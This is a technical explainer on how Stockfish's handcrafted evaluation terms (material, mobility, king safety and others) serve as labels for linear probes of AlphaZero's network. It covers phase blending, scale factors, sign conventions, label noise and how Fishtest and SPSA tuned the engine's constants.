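# Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation terms as labels for probing learned chess networks

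## How an engine's score becomes a label for a neural network

Stockfish is a free chess engine, a program that takes a position and returns a move and a number for how well each side stands. For many years that number came from a formula its programmers wrote by hand, a sum of separately named scores for material, mobility, king safety and so on. A small neural network, NNUE, has since replaced the formula, but researchers have used the old scores to study AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and contains no handwritten chess strategy, so researchers can't read off what it has learned. To find out, they need a numerical version of each chess idea to compare with the numbers inside the network. Stockfish supplies dozens of these under familiar names.

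McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) and published a shorter account under the same title in the journal PNAS (2022). How far their results apply to chess ideas, as opposed to Stockfish's numbers for them, depends partly on how the engine used those numbers.

### Search and static evaluation

A chess engine chooses its move by search. It plays out its possible moves on an internal board, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, down to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line without looking at further moves, and this score is called the static evaluation. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move at every turn, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

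An engine that could search every line to the end of the game would need only three scores, for a win, a draw and a loss, as Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* points out. No engine can do that, so the static evaluation stands in as an approximation whose main purpose is to compare positions with one another. The same page gives the formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed in 1949:

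$$
\begin{aligned}
f = {} & 200(K-K') + 9(Q-Q') + 5(R-R') + 3(B-B'+N-N') + (P-P') \\
& - 0.5(D-D'+S-S'+I-I') + 0.1(M-M') + \dots
\end{aligned}
$$

The letters K, Q, R, B, N and P count one side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count its doubled, blocked and isolated pawns, M counts its legal moves, and the primed letters are the same counts for the opponent. The score is measured in pawns. Engine programmers often use hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns. In Shannon's formula, an extra legal move adds 10 centipawns.

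Like Shannon's evaluation, Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation adds up named components, called evaluation terms, and subtracts Black's score from White's. Stockfish's terms are much more elaborate, and each has two values, a middlegame value for a full board and an endgame value for a nearly empty one. Stockfish combines the two into a phased value, weighting them by the phase, a number computed from the pieces left on the board.

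A search that stops at a fixed depth can end in the middle of an exchange, where the static evaluation is misleading. Suppose the last move searched is a queen capturing a pawn that another pawn defends. The static evaluation counts the extra pawn but not the loss of the queen one move later. Engines therefore run a quiescence search, a short extra search of captures and similar forcing moves, before they rely on the score. Netlib's *Quiescence Searching* describes a scheme in which the side to move can either accept the current static evaluation or try to improve its position by tactics, and the search stops only when the position is quiet. *Quiescent Search* (2026) gives the same reason for the extra search, quoting a comment in an engine's source code that tactical moves "may confuse the static eval".

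McGrath and colleagues note that Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to encode what the engine finds by looking ahead, because other code brings that information into the final score. A researcher who calls the evaluation function directly gets a score that lacks this information. The function also scores positions halfway through an exchange, where the engine would keep searching during a game.

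### AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero also searches, using Monte Carlo tree search, but a neural network supplies the evaluations and the first guesses at good moves. The network receives a position as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 like the board. For the current position and each of the seven before it, separate grids mark the squares of each type of piece on each side, such as the player's knights or the opponent's rooks. Other grids hold castling rights, repetitions and move counts.

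These numbers pass through 20 residual blocks. A block combines each square's numbers with those of its neighbours, does so a second time, and adds the result to what came in:

$$z^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{l-1} + g^{l}(z^{l-1})\big)$$

Here $z^{l}$ denotes the activations, the numbers block $l$ outputs; $g^{l}$ is the block's calculation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. Each block combines information only from nearby squares, so the network needs several blocks to trace a bishop's path from one corner of the board to the other.

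After the last block, the network splits into two outputs. The policy output is a probability for each possible move, and the value output is a number between −1 and +1 for the expected result of the game. ChessBase, a chess software company with a news site, contrasts Stockfish, which breaks a position down into concepts and combines them, with AlphaZero, which produces its value without explicitly stated intermediate steps. The 16,384 activations are not labeled with the concepts they may represent.

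Training starts from random weights. AlphaZero plays against itself, running 800 simulations of its search before each move, and the training procedure adjusts the network to predict the move probabilities produced by the search and the result of the game. McGrath and colleagues ran this for a million steps, with 4,096 positions in each. After every 1,000 steps, a fresh copy of the network took over the self-play. Saved copies, or checkpoints, preserve the network at each stage. Training uses no human games or Stockfish scores, so if the activations track a human idea, the network must have learned something like it from self-play.

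### Probes and r²

A probe is a small model that predicts a label from the activations. The network stays frozen while researchers fit the probe. For a label that can take any numerical value, the probe in the AlphaZero study is linear:

$$g(z) = w^{\top}z + b$$

It multiplies each of the 16,384 activations by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$. If $c_n$ is the label of training position $n$ and $z_n$ the activations for that position, the fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise

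$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w^{\top}z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda\lvert b\rvert$$

The first part is the average squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. It penalizes every non-zero weight, which usually drives most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. McGrath and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each probe, from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01, by checking the fit on a validation set. They deliberately used a weak model because a powerful one might compute mobility from the piece positions, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

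For yes-or-no labels, such as whether the player is in check, they passed the same weighted sum through a logistic function, which turns it into a probability.

The score for a numerical label is r², computed on $M$ test positions that played no part in the fitting:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{m}(c_m - g(z_m))^2}{\sum_{m}(c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

The denominator is the squared error from always guessing the mean label $\bar{c}$. If the labels have a standard deviation of 40 centipawns and the probe's root-mean-square error is 20, then r² is 1 − 400/1600, or 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the mean scores 0. Yes-or-no labels have a comparable score, which is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect accuracy.

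A high r² shows only that a weighted sum of the network's activations predicts the label well. The board already determines every label, and a program could compute them all from the input, so the network cannot add information about the position. Its blocks can rearrange the information so that a weighted sum is enough to extract it. McGrath and colleagues interpret a rise in r² as more information becoming accessible to an observer who can use only linear models.

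A low r² can also mislead, for reasons unrelated to the label. McGrath and colleagues imagine 64 activations, one per square, where only the one for the square of an enemy queen that the player can capture is active. The network then contains all the information the probe needs. But queens are in danger more often on some squares than on others, and a strong enough L1 penalty would keep the weights for the common squares and drop the rest. The probe would miss some captures, and r² would fall below 1.

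### The design of the AlphaZero study

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human games. They computed the labels and AlphaZero's activations for every position, removed duplicate positions, and then sampled 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no labels, they balanced the sets so that half the answers were yes. Because some features are rare, the smallest of these training sets had 50,363 positions.

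They fitted a separate probe for each label at each block and repeated this at many checkpoints. With 209 labels and 20 blocks, each checkpoint required 4,180 probes. They plotted each label's scores on a grid, with network depth on one axis and training time on the other, and called this a what–when–where plot.

The study had three baselines. One fitted probes to the raw input, another fitted them to the activations of an untrained network with random weights, and the last replaced the labels with random numbers. Probes for the random numbers scored zero everywhere. These baselines are good checks on whether training made a label easier to extract, but they don't test whether the label measures what its name suggests, because the trained and untrained networks are probed for the same label.

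The researchers programmed 116 of the 209 labels themselves. These are mostly simple facts and counts, such as whether a side has a pinned knight, how many isolated pawns it has, and whether it can capture the opposing queen. The other 93 came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which has 13 named terms.

| Evaluation term | What the score draws on | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Material | a value for each piece, which changes with the phase of the game | 3 |
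| Imbalance | how the two sides' piece counts compare, type by type | 3 |
| Pawns | isolated, doubled, backward and other pawn formations | 3 |
| Total | all the terms together | 3 |
| Knights | for example, knights on strong squares under a pawn's protection | 9 |
| Bishops | for example, pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | 9 |
| Rooks | for example, rooks on files free of pawns | 9 |
| Queens | for example, pins and discovered attacks against the queen | 9 |
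| Mobility | the number of squares the pieces attack | 9 |
| King safety | enemy pieces bearing on the king's surroundings, and its pawn shelter | 9 |
| Threats | undefended pieces, pawn moves that would attack a bigger piece, and others | 9 |
| Passed pawns | how far pawns with no enemy pawn in their way have advanced | 9 |
| Space | safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files | 9 |

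The variants come from the way Stockfish reports a term. For mobility, it reports a score for White, a score for Black and a total, which is White's score minus Black's. Each of the three has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a phased value, so mobility yields nine labels. Material, imbalance, pawns and the overall total exist only as a difference between the sides and yield three labels each. Ferdy's 2015 forum post *SF6 eval command output* shows this layout in a printout from Stockfish 6's debugging command. The same layout accounts exactly for the 93 labels from Stockfish 8, with nine terms of nine variants each (81) and four terms of three each (12).

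These 93 labels overlap heavily. The total for mobility is by definition White's score minus Black's, and the phased value blends two others. McGrath and colleagues concentrated on the phased totals, the highest-level version of each term, so most of their discussion of Stockfish's terms is based on about a dozen numbers.

### Engine label and intended concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, specified in advance, that turns the network's input into a number. By that definition, Stockfish's mobility function is itself a concept, and a probe that predicts it well has found it. The difficulty arises when a reader takes a high r² to mean that AlphaZero represents mobility, because chess players use that word to mean roughly how freely the pieces can move. The players' idea is the intended concept, which the researcher wants to test for. The probe has to predict Stockfish's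 number for that idea, called the engine label.

For many of the 116 custom labels, the label and the concept are nearly the same, because a few lines of code can check a fact such as whether a knight is pinned to its king. A Stockfish term is a score that combines which features are present and how much weight the engine gives each one. McGrath and colleagues write that a low r² for such a term could mean that the network does not compute the features, or that it weights them differently. They call their choice of ground truth arbitrary and add that no grandmaster's judgement of a position is equivalent to Stockfish's.

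The position in Ferdy's printout shows how much a label can differ from the concept it is meant to represent. The simplest reading of mobility, Shannon's, is the number of legal moves. White, to move, has 39, and Black would have 37 if it were Black's turn, so White is slightly ahead. For the same position, Stockfish 6 gives mobility a middlegame value of −0.13, which puts Black ahead by 13 centipawns, and an endgame value of +0.31, which puts White ahead by 31. Stockfish's programmers may well have had good reasons for these values, since they wanted to win games rather than count moves. But a researcher who uses the middlegame value as a label for which side has more legal moves will get the wrong sign here.

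Such a gap between the engine label and the intended concept is systematic label noise. "Noise" here refers only to the departure from the intended concept, which is not random. The label is an exact function of the position, so Stockfish 6 prints −0.13 for Ferdy's position on every run, and the departure is the same each time.

The distinction matters for what a larger dataset can do. Write the engine label as

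$$c(x) = h(x) + e(x)$$

where $x$ is the position, $h$ is the intended concept on the label's scale, and $e$ is the gap. If $e$ were random, with an average of zero in every position, the errors would cancel over many examples and the probe's weights would settle on those that best predict $h$. When $e$ is a fixed function of the position, there is nothing to cancel. The weights settle on those that best predict $h + e$. For an ordinary least-squares probe without the L1 penalty the algebra is exact: the fitted weights are the weights one would get for $h$ alone plus the weights one would get for $e$ alone.

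Held-out test positions do not expose the gap either. The same function labels the training and test sets, so fitting Stockfish's peculiarities improves a probe's test score. McGrath and colleagues make a similar observation about confounders, which are properties that accompany a concept but are distinct from it. They note that testing on new positions shows that the association carries over, but not whether the network contains the concept or the confounder.

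The r² can therefore understate or overstate how well a network represents mobility. A network that tracked legal moves perfectly but had nothing resembling Stockfish's piece-by-piece valuations would score below 1 on the mobility label. It would score higher if its activations happened to line up with those valuations, though it might be no better at identifying which side can move more freely.

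*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* makes the broader objection that any use of human knowledge to study AlphaZero limits what researchers can discover in it. Systematic label noise is a narrower problem that affects even researchers looking only for human ideas. For them, the practical question is how large $e$ is, which varies by evaluation term.

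## Blending middlegame and endgame values into one number

A king in the middle of the board is in danger while the queens are on, but it is often useful once they are gone and it can help its own pawns. No single fixed score for the king's position fits both situations, so Stockfish blends a middlegame value and an endgame value, a method called tapered evaluation. McGrath and colleagues concentrated on the blended results, called phased values, which change when pieces leave the board even if the feature named in the label stays the same.

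### From two values to one

Stockfish packs a term's middlegame and endgame values into a single integer, so it can add both with one operation. It sums these pairs over all the terms and blends the two totals once, at the end. The values are in internal units, with a pawn in Stockfish 8 worth 188 in the middlegame and 248 in the endgame.

Engines usually interpolate between the middlegame and endgame values according to the material left on the board, ignoring pawns, as the programmer H.G. Muller explains in the forum thread *Early / middle / end game transitions*. This avoids a sudden switch, which could make the score jump after a single exchange. In Muller's example, a queen counts 6, a rook 3, and a knight or bishop 1, so the phase runs from 32 at the start of the game down to 0.

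Stockfish 8 uses a finer scale. It adds up the middlegame values of both sides' pieces, leaving out kings and pawns: 753 for a knight, 826 for a bishop, 1,285 for a rook and 2,513 for a queen. If the sum $N$ lies above 15,258 or below 3,915, Stockfish replaces it with that limit. The phase is then

$$P = \left\lfloor 128 \times \frac{N - 3915}{15258 - 3915} \right\rfloor$$

At the start of the game $N$ is 16,482, so $P$ has its maximum value of 128. Exchanging one pair of knights lowers $P$ to 124. When each side has only a king, a queen and some pawns, $P$ is 12.

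The two limits are engineering settings. In the forum thread *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, a user asks what they are based on and notes that they stayed the same when the middlegame piece values later changed. The formula is in a different file in newer code. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20170715-0528* records that the programmer Marco Costalba moved it in July 2017 without changing what it does.

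If $M$ and $E$ are the middlegame and endgame totals, the blended score is

$$V = \frac{1}{128}\left[M P + E\,(128 - P)\,\frac{s}{64}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the scale factor, which is 64 in most positions and then drops out.

### The same pawns without the queens

The position in Ferdy's printout has both queens, all four rooks, one knight of each color, one white bishop and two black ones. With Stockfish 8's piece values, $N$ is 14,150 and $P$ is 115, so the middlegame value gets 90% of the weight. Without the queens, $P$ would be 58 and the middlegame value would get 45%.

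The table applies these weights to two of the pairs that Stockfish 6 printed for the position, in centipawns.

| Term (White minus Black) | Middlegame value | Endgame value | Phased value with queens | Phased value without queens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | +1 | +13 | +2 | +8 |
| Mobility, with the pair held fixed | −13 | +31 | −9 | +11 |

The pawns term depends only on the pawns, so removing the queens doesn't change its middlegame and endgame values, but the phased label still rises from 2 to 8 centipawns. The mobility row also holds both values fixed to isolate the effect of the blend, and its label changes from favouring Black to favouring White. That row is artificial, because removing the queens would also remove their mobility.

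### The scale factor

Some material advantages rarely win, so Stockfish uses a scale factor $s$ to shrink the endgame part of the score. Eelco de Groot gives the example of bishops on opposite colours, where the factor brings the score closer to a draw. A 2022 copy of Stockfish's code also shrinks the score when the side that is ahead has no pawns and leads by at most a bishop's worth of pieces. In that case, $s$ is 0 if that side's pieces are worth less than a rook. Otherwise, it is 4 if the opponent's pieces are worth no more than a bishop, and 14 if they are worth more.

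King, rook and bishop against king and rook falls into the last group. $P$ is 0, so only the endgame value counts, and Stockfish multiplies it by 14/64. With Stockfish 8's piece values, this reduces the value of the extra bishop from 3.6 pawns to 0.8. YaneuraOu's *stockfish dd materialendgameetc* (2015), an annotated copy of older Stockfish code, includes a programmer's comment that the engine divides the score for this ending by about four, which leaves it below one pawn.

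Stockfish applies $s$ to the sum of the terms, so anyone defining a phased mobility label has to choose whether to include it. If the label includes $s$, mobility in the rook-and-bishop ending shrinks to about a fifth, although the pieces can reach the same squares. The label would also depend on features unrelated to mobility, because Stockfish chooses $s$ for whichever side is ahead in the endgame total. If the label leaves $s$ out, the phased terms no longer add up to the engine's score. McGrath and colleagues define the phased value as a weighted sum based on the phase, a definition that leaves $s$ out if taken literally.

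### Reading labels off the printout

In Stockfish 6, the `eval` command lists the individual handcrafted terms, but only with their middlegame and endgame values. The printout has no column for each term's blended value, and it gives neither the phase nor the scale factor. In a 2025 copy of the code, the command no longer lists the handcrafted terms.

Ferdy ran into this problem while writing a program to annotate games. It was meant to add the comment "White has superior piece mobility" when White led by at least half a pawn, and for that it needed one number instead of −0.13 and +0.31. Others in the thread suggested working out the phase from the printed totals, which are −3.21 for the middlegame, −2.76 for the endgame and −3.09 for the final evaluation. If $x$ is the middlegame's share of the weight, then

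$$-3.21x - 2.76(1-x) = -3.09$$

and $x$ is 0.73. But counting the pieces with Stockfish 6's own constants, which differ slightly from Stockfish 8's, gives a phase of 113 out of 128, or 0.88. The discrepancy comes from a bonus of about 0.07 pawns for the side to move, which the engine includes in the final evaluation but not in the two totals. With the correct phase the blend comes to −3.16, and adding the bonus gives the printed −3.09.

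The shortcut gives a phased mobility of −0.01, when it should be −0.08. The error grows as the two totals get closer, because solving for $x$ means dividing by the difference between them. It is safer to compute the phase from the pieces or to change the engine to print it.

The printed numbers are also rounded to two decimals, after Stockfish divides each value by the endgame value of a pawn. In Stockfish 8, a middlegame pawn therefore prints as 0.76. Stockfish subtracts Black's score from White's before rounding, so Ferdy's printout shows 0.24 and 0.16 for space but a total of 0.09. An error of one centipawn hardly matters for mobility, but it matters more for the pawns term, whose middlegame total in that position is 0.01.

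In some positions, Stockfish's evaluation stops before it reaches the terms. The endgame code has separate functions for endings such as king and pawn against king, or queen against rook. When one side has only a king left, the function gives the other side a higher score for driving that king to the edge and bringing its own king closer. The table of terms starts filled with zeros, so in these endings a mobility of 0.00 can mean that the engine never calculated mobility. Some versions also stop early when material and pawns put one side far ahead.

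Stockfish's programmers wrote the evaluation for positions where the side to move is not in check. The 2025 version prints no score for a position in check. Older versions can print one, although the engine would not use it in a game. Random positions from human games include checks, so a researcher has to decide whether to drop these positions or accept their scores.

### From White and Black to "mine" and "opponent"

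Stockfish's evaluation function returns its score from the point of view of the side to move, while the printout gives all scores from White's. When Black is to move, AlphaZero flips the board horizontally and vertically, so the pieces of the side to move always start from the same end of the network's input. McGrath and colleagues therefore relabelled White's and Black's scores as "mine" and "opponent".

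For a one-sided label, the conversion swaps the two scores when Black is to move. For a difference it reverses the sign:

$$c_{\text{mine}} - c_{\text{opponent}} = t\,(c_{\text{White}} - c_{\text{Black}})$$

where $t$ is +1 if White is to move and −1 if Black is. A researcher who takes the final score from the evaluation function must not reverse it again, but one who takes it from the printout must.

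Forgetting the conversion would ruin the difference labels. Suppose the activations encode the mover's advantage perfectly, and each colour is to move in half the positions. The same activations go with a positive label half the time and an equally large negative label the other half, so the best prediction is zero and r² is about 0. The input includes a grid for the side to move, but a linear probe can only add that information, not multiply by it. More generally, if a random share $q$ of the labels has the wrong sign and the average advantage is zero, r² falls to $(1-2q)^2$ times its proper value. With five percent of the signs wrong, an r² of 1 would drop to 0.81.

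The same mistake can leave a probe's r² on one-sided labels almost unchanged. If the two sides' scores have equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$, a probe can still reach an r² of $(1+\rho)/2$ by predicting their average. With a correlation of 0.8 that is 0.9, so someone who looked only at the one-sided labels could easily miss the mistake.

McGrath and colleagues probably got the signs right. They report an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's phased total score, which would be hard to explain if half the labels had the wrong sign.

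### What a probe gains by knowing the phase

In Ferdy's printout, White's mobility is worth 0.40 in the middlegame and 1.38 in the endgame. If White had these same two values in every position, the label blended by phase would still vary between 0.40 and 1.38. A probe that used only the phase would then score an r² of 1 without learning which positions give White's pieces more freedom.

Real pairs vary. Write the phased label as $y = pm + (1-p)e$, where $p$ is $P/128$ and $m$ and $e$ are the middlegame and endgame values. If the pair varies independently of the phase, the phase alone gives

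$$r^2_{\text{phase}} = \frac{(\bar m - \bar e)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

For example, suppose the average middlegame and endgame values are 0.8 pawns apart and $p$ has a standard deviation of 0.3. The phase then contributes a standard deviation of 0.24 pawns. If everything else contributes the same amount, a probe can score 0.5 from the phase alone. In real games, the middlegame and endgame values also change as pieces come off the board, so the actual score for mobility could be higher or lower.

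The phase is easy to extract because, between its two limits, it is a weighted count of the pieces. McGrath and colleagues found that probes could predict a simple piece count for either side from every layer, including the raw input, and at every stage of training. Their raw-input baseline should therefore capture most of the phase's contribution, so the phase should not explain an r² well above that baseline.

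White-minus-Black labels behave differently. Their average values are close to zero in both phases, so the phase by itself predicts almost nothing. But the blend can hide knowledge that the network does have. Take a term with an endgame value of zero, like space in Ferdy's printout, so that $y = pm$. A network might represent $m$ exactly without multiplying it by the phase. If $m$ averages zero and is independent of the phase, the best linear probe then scores

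$$r^2 = \frac{(\mathrm{E}[p])^2}{\mathrm{E}[p^2]}$$

If phases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the blend means a probe can explain only 75% of the label's variance, even when the network represents the feature perfectly. Researchers can partly correct for phase by comparing positions with similar material.

### One-sided labels and differences in a second study

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used the Stockfish 8 labels to check a method for finding concepts in AlphaZero. They took 30,000 positions from human games and treated the top 5% on each label as containing the concept and the rest as lacking it. They paired positions from the two groups at random and looked for a sparse vector $v$ that satisfies

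$$v \cdot z^{+} \ge v \cdot z^{-}$$

for every training pair, where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the activations with and without the concept. The score is the share of test pairs for which the inequality holds, so guessing would give about 0.5. (As written, a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint, so the actual computation presumably also required some margin between the two sides.)

The average over all the Stockfish labels was between 0.73 and 0.77, depending on the layer. The bishop labels show how much the choice of variant matters:

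| Bishop label | Last shared block | Value output, layer 1 | Value output, layer 2 | Policy output, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, middlegame | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| White, endgame | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| White, phased | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Black, middlegame | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Black, endgame | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Black, phased | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Difference, middlegame | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
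| Difference, endgame | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Difference, phased | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With one exception, the one-sided labels score 0.9 or 1.0, while the differences score between 0.4 and 0.8. For mobility, every one-sided label scores 1.0 in every layer, and the differences score between 0.4 and 0.9.

The scores don't show that AlphaZero represents how good each side's bishops are but not whose are better. They measure only whether a vector can tell positions with a label's highest 5% of values from other positions, which may be possible without much information about bishops. A side with no bishops gets a value of 0 on this term, whereas both sides' bishops get negative values in Ferdy's position, so a fairly high value can simply mean that there are no bishops to penalise. The phase may also help separate the positions, since it scored 1.0 in all four layers when Schut and colleagues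 tested it as a label of its own.

Subtracting Black's score from White's removes whatever the two have in common, including much of the effect of the phase. The errors remain. If each one-sided label has an r² of $R$, the errors are independent and the two labels have a correlation of $\rho$, then subtracting one prediction from the other gives an r² of

$$1 - \frac{1-R}{1-\rho}$$

When $R$ is 0.9 and $\rho$ is 0.8, that is only 0.5. A probe can therefore predict one-sided labels much better than their difference, even when every label is correct.

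Failing to convert from White and Black to "mine" and "opponent" would produce a similar pattern, with high scores for one side and scores near chance for the difference. Schut and colleagues call the variants White and Black in their table but refer to McGrath and colleagues for the details, so they may well have converted them. The differences for space score between 0.7 and 1.0 in their middlegame and phased versions, which is some evidence that they did. This evidence isn't decisive, because big differences in space need a fairly full board, and a vector could detect that from the phase.

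The individual scores are also noisy. The six endgame labels for space and queens all have the same four scores (0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3). In Ferdy's printout, all six values are 0.00. If they are zero in every position, the "top 5%" is an arbitrary selection and the score should be near 0.5. Phased king safety for White scores 0.0 in the last shared block and 1.0 in the other three layers, which looks more like a failed computation than a fact about chess. A single 0.4 or 0.8 for the bishops is therefore weak evidence, though the gap between one-sided labels and differences recurs across several terms.

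The imbalance scores may show how Schut and colleagues calculated their phased labels. In YaneuraOu's copy of the older code, Stockfish uses the same imbalance number for the middlegame and the endgame, and both columns of Ferdy's printout show −0.63. A weighted average of two equal numbers is the same number, so the phased label should match the other two. The middlegame and endgame labels have identical scores (0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4), but the phased label has 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Including the scale factor would explain the difference, because it shrinks only the endgame part. Small rounding differences might also explain it, if they change which positions make the top 5%.

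## Tuning for search, and what this leaves out of the total score

The middlegame and endgame values that Stockfish blends come from constants in its code, such as a bonus for a rook on a file without pawns. Programmers usually proposed these constants from their knowledge of chess. They tested changes by having the whole program, including its search, play against a slightly altered copy of itself, and kept the version that scored better. These tests did not measure how well the mobility score matches a chess player's idea of mobility.

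### How Fishtest decides on a change

The games run on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's documentation, each computer downloads a set of openings and the source code of both versions, compiles them, plays a batch of games and uploads the results. A server adds up the results and stops the test once they are statistically significant.

Programmers measure playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a difference of $d$ points predicts a match score of

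$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

An advantage of 1 Elo corresponds to a score of 50.14%. Most changes to a strong engine are worth no more than a few Elo, and Stockfish's documentation says that measuring such differences typically takes tens of thousands of games.

To avoid playing more games than necessary, Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses, that the change is worth $e_0$ Elo and that it is worth $e_1$, and keeps a running log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which rises as the results fit $e_1$ better than $e_0$. The change passes if the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails if it drops to −2.94. These limits are $\pm\ln(0.95/0.05)$, so each kind of mistake has a probability of about 5%. The main advantage over a fixed match, as Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains, is that nobody has to know in advance how many games the test will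 need. For small differences,

$$\mathrm{LLR} \approx \frac{(e_1 - e_0)\left(\hat e - \frac{e_0 + e_1}{2}\right)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\hat e$ is the measured difference and $\sigma$ its standard error.

VandeVondele (2018) reports in *Dev Builds » 20180315-0825* that a tidier version of some search code passed a test in March 2018 after 14,568 games, with 3,011 wins, 2,877 losses and 8,680 draws. That is a score of 50.46%, or +3.2 Elo with a standard error of 1.8. The test's two hypotheses were −3 and +1 on the scale Fishtest then used, or about −1.9 and +0.6 in ordinary Elo at this draw rate. The formula gives an LLR of 2.96, matching VandeVondele's message. The new code made the same decisions as the old and was at best a little faster, so much of the +3.2 was probably luck. Passing such a test makes it unlikely that a change does harm, but gives little information about how much Elo the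 change gains.

The testing rules have changed since Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, but the principle is the same. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change must now pass two tests, the first with 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move and the second with 60 seconds plus 0.6. The limits are looser for changes that remove code, because the tests only have to show that the engine doesn't get weaker. In the example on that page, a programmer deleted a multiplier from the evaluation after 38,008 short games and 91,232 longer ones.

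Programmers can remove a feature from the code because another term already rewards it, or because the search finds its consequences anyway. Anyone using Stockfish's mobility or king safety score as a label therefore can't assume that the programmers thought a missing feature was irrelevant to that concept.

### Adjusting many constants at once

The evaluation has hundreds of constants, too many to test individually. For tuning, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, Fishtest uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which changes many constants at random in the same game. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, explains the saving. The usual way to find out which direction improves each of $p$ parameters is to nudge them one at a time, which takes $2p$ measurements. SPSA nudges all of them together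 and takes two measurements, however many parameters there are. If $y$ is a noisy measurement of the loss, $\theta$ the list of parameters, $\Delta$ a list of random signs and $c$ the size of the nudge, the estimated slope for parameter $i$ is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{y(\theta + c\Delta) - y(\theta - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}$$

and each parameter then takes a small step against its slope.

In chess, the two nudged versions can simply play each other. Joona Kiiski, one of Stockfish's programmers, wrote a script that does this and published it under his username. zamar, in *SPSA Tuner for Stockfish Chess Engine*, replaces the difference between the two measurements with the result of a game. Fishtest plays two games per step and uses wins minus losses, $W - L$, so the update is

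$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + R_k\,c_k\,\Delta_i\,(W - L)$$

Both $c_k$ and $R_k$ shrink as the step number $k$ grows, so the constants move quickly at first and settle later. The formulas are $c_k = c_0/(1+k)^{\gamma}$ and $R_k = a_k/c_k^2$, where $a_k = a_0/(A+1+k)^{\alpha}$. Pseudo-code on the Chess Programming Wiki sets $\alpha$ to 0.602 and $\gamma$ to 0.101. For evaluation constants, zamar recommends a final $c_k$ of 4 centipawns and a final $R_k$ of 0.002.

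For example, two bonuses might start at $u$ = 30 and $v$ = 20 centipawns, with random signs of plus for $u$ and minus for $v$. A version with (34, 16) plays two games against a version with (26, 24), winning one and drawing the other. Each bonus moves by 0.002 × 4 × 1 = 0.008 in the winner's direction, to 30.008 and 19.992. Next time both signs are plus, and the version with the higher bonuses loses both games. Each bonus falls by 0.002 × 4 × 2 = 0.016, to 29.992 and 19.976.

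A single step moves both bonuses because its results don't show which one won the games. Over many steps, though, each bonus moves on average according to its own effect. If strength rises by $s_u$ for each centipawn on $u$ and by $s_v$ for each centipawn on $v$, the expected result is proportional to $s_u\Delta_u + s_v\Delta_v$. Multiplying by $\Delta_u$, as the update does, gives $s_u + s_v\Delta_u\Delta_v$. The second term averages to zero because the signs are independent, leaving $s_u$.

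That average emerges slowly. Stockfish's programmers used a similar method before they had Fishtest. Kiiski described it in 2011, again as zamar, in *Stockfish's tuning method*, which reports gains of 40 to 70 Elo from tuning 7 to 35 variables at a time over 30,000 to 100,000 very fast games. The important variables moved towards their best values while the others took "a random walk". Eventually the random changes outweighed the improvements and the engine got weaker, so the programmers had to choose when to stop. Rémi Coulom, who developed a rival tuning method, replied that this was close to SPSA but lacked its shrinking steps. Shrinking the steps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Stockfish's current instructions still warn that tuning many values at once produces random change, and that values the engine seldom uses may hardly move.

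Whole tables of bonuses were hardest to tune, because changing a single entry barely affects the results. The programmers therefore adjusted each table with two numbers:

$$\text{new} = \text{old} + \text{bias} + \text{old} \times \frac{\text{amplitude}}{100}$$

With a bias of 2 and an amplitude of 10, entries of 10 and 30 become 13 and 35. Marco Costalba compared these two settings to the brightness and contrast knobs on an old television. They shift and stretch the whole table but keep the relative spacing of entries that a programmer originally chose.

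### How two terms can trade weight

A rook on a file without pawns earns a bonus in Stockfish's rooks term. It usually also has more squares to move to, which earns it a bonus in the mobility term. If both terms rewarded the same feature $f$, with bonuses $u$ and $v$, the total would contain $(u+v)f$. An engine with bonuses of 30 and 20 would then play the same moves as one with 10 and 40, so no number of games could show which split is right.

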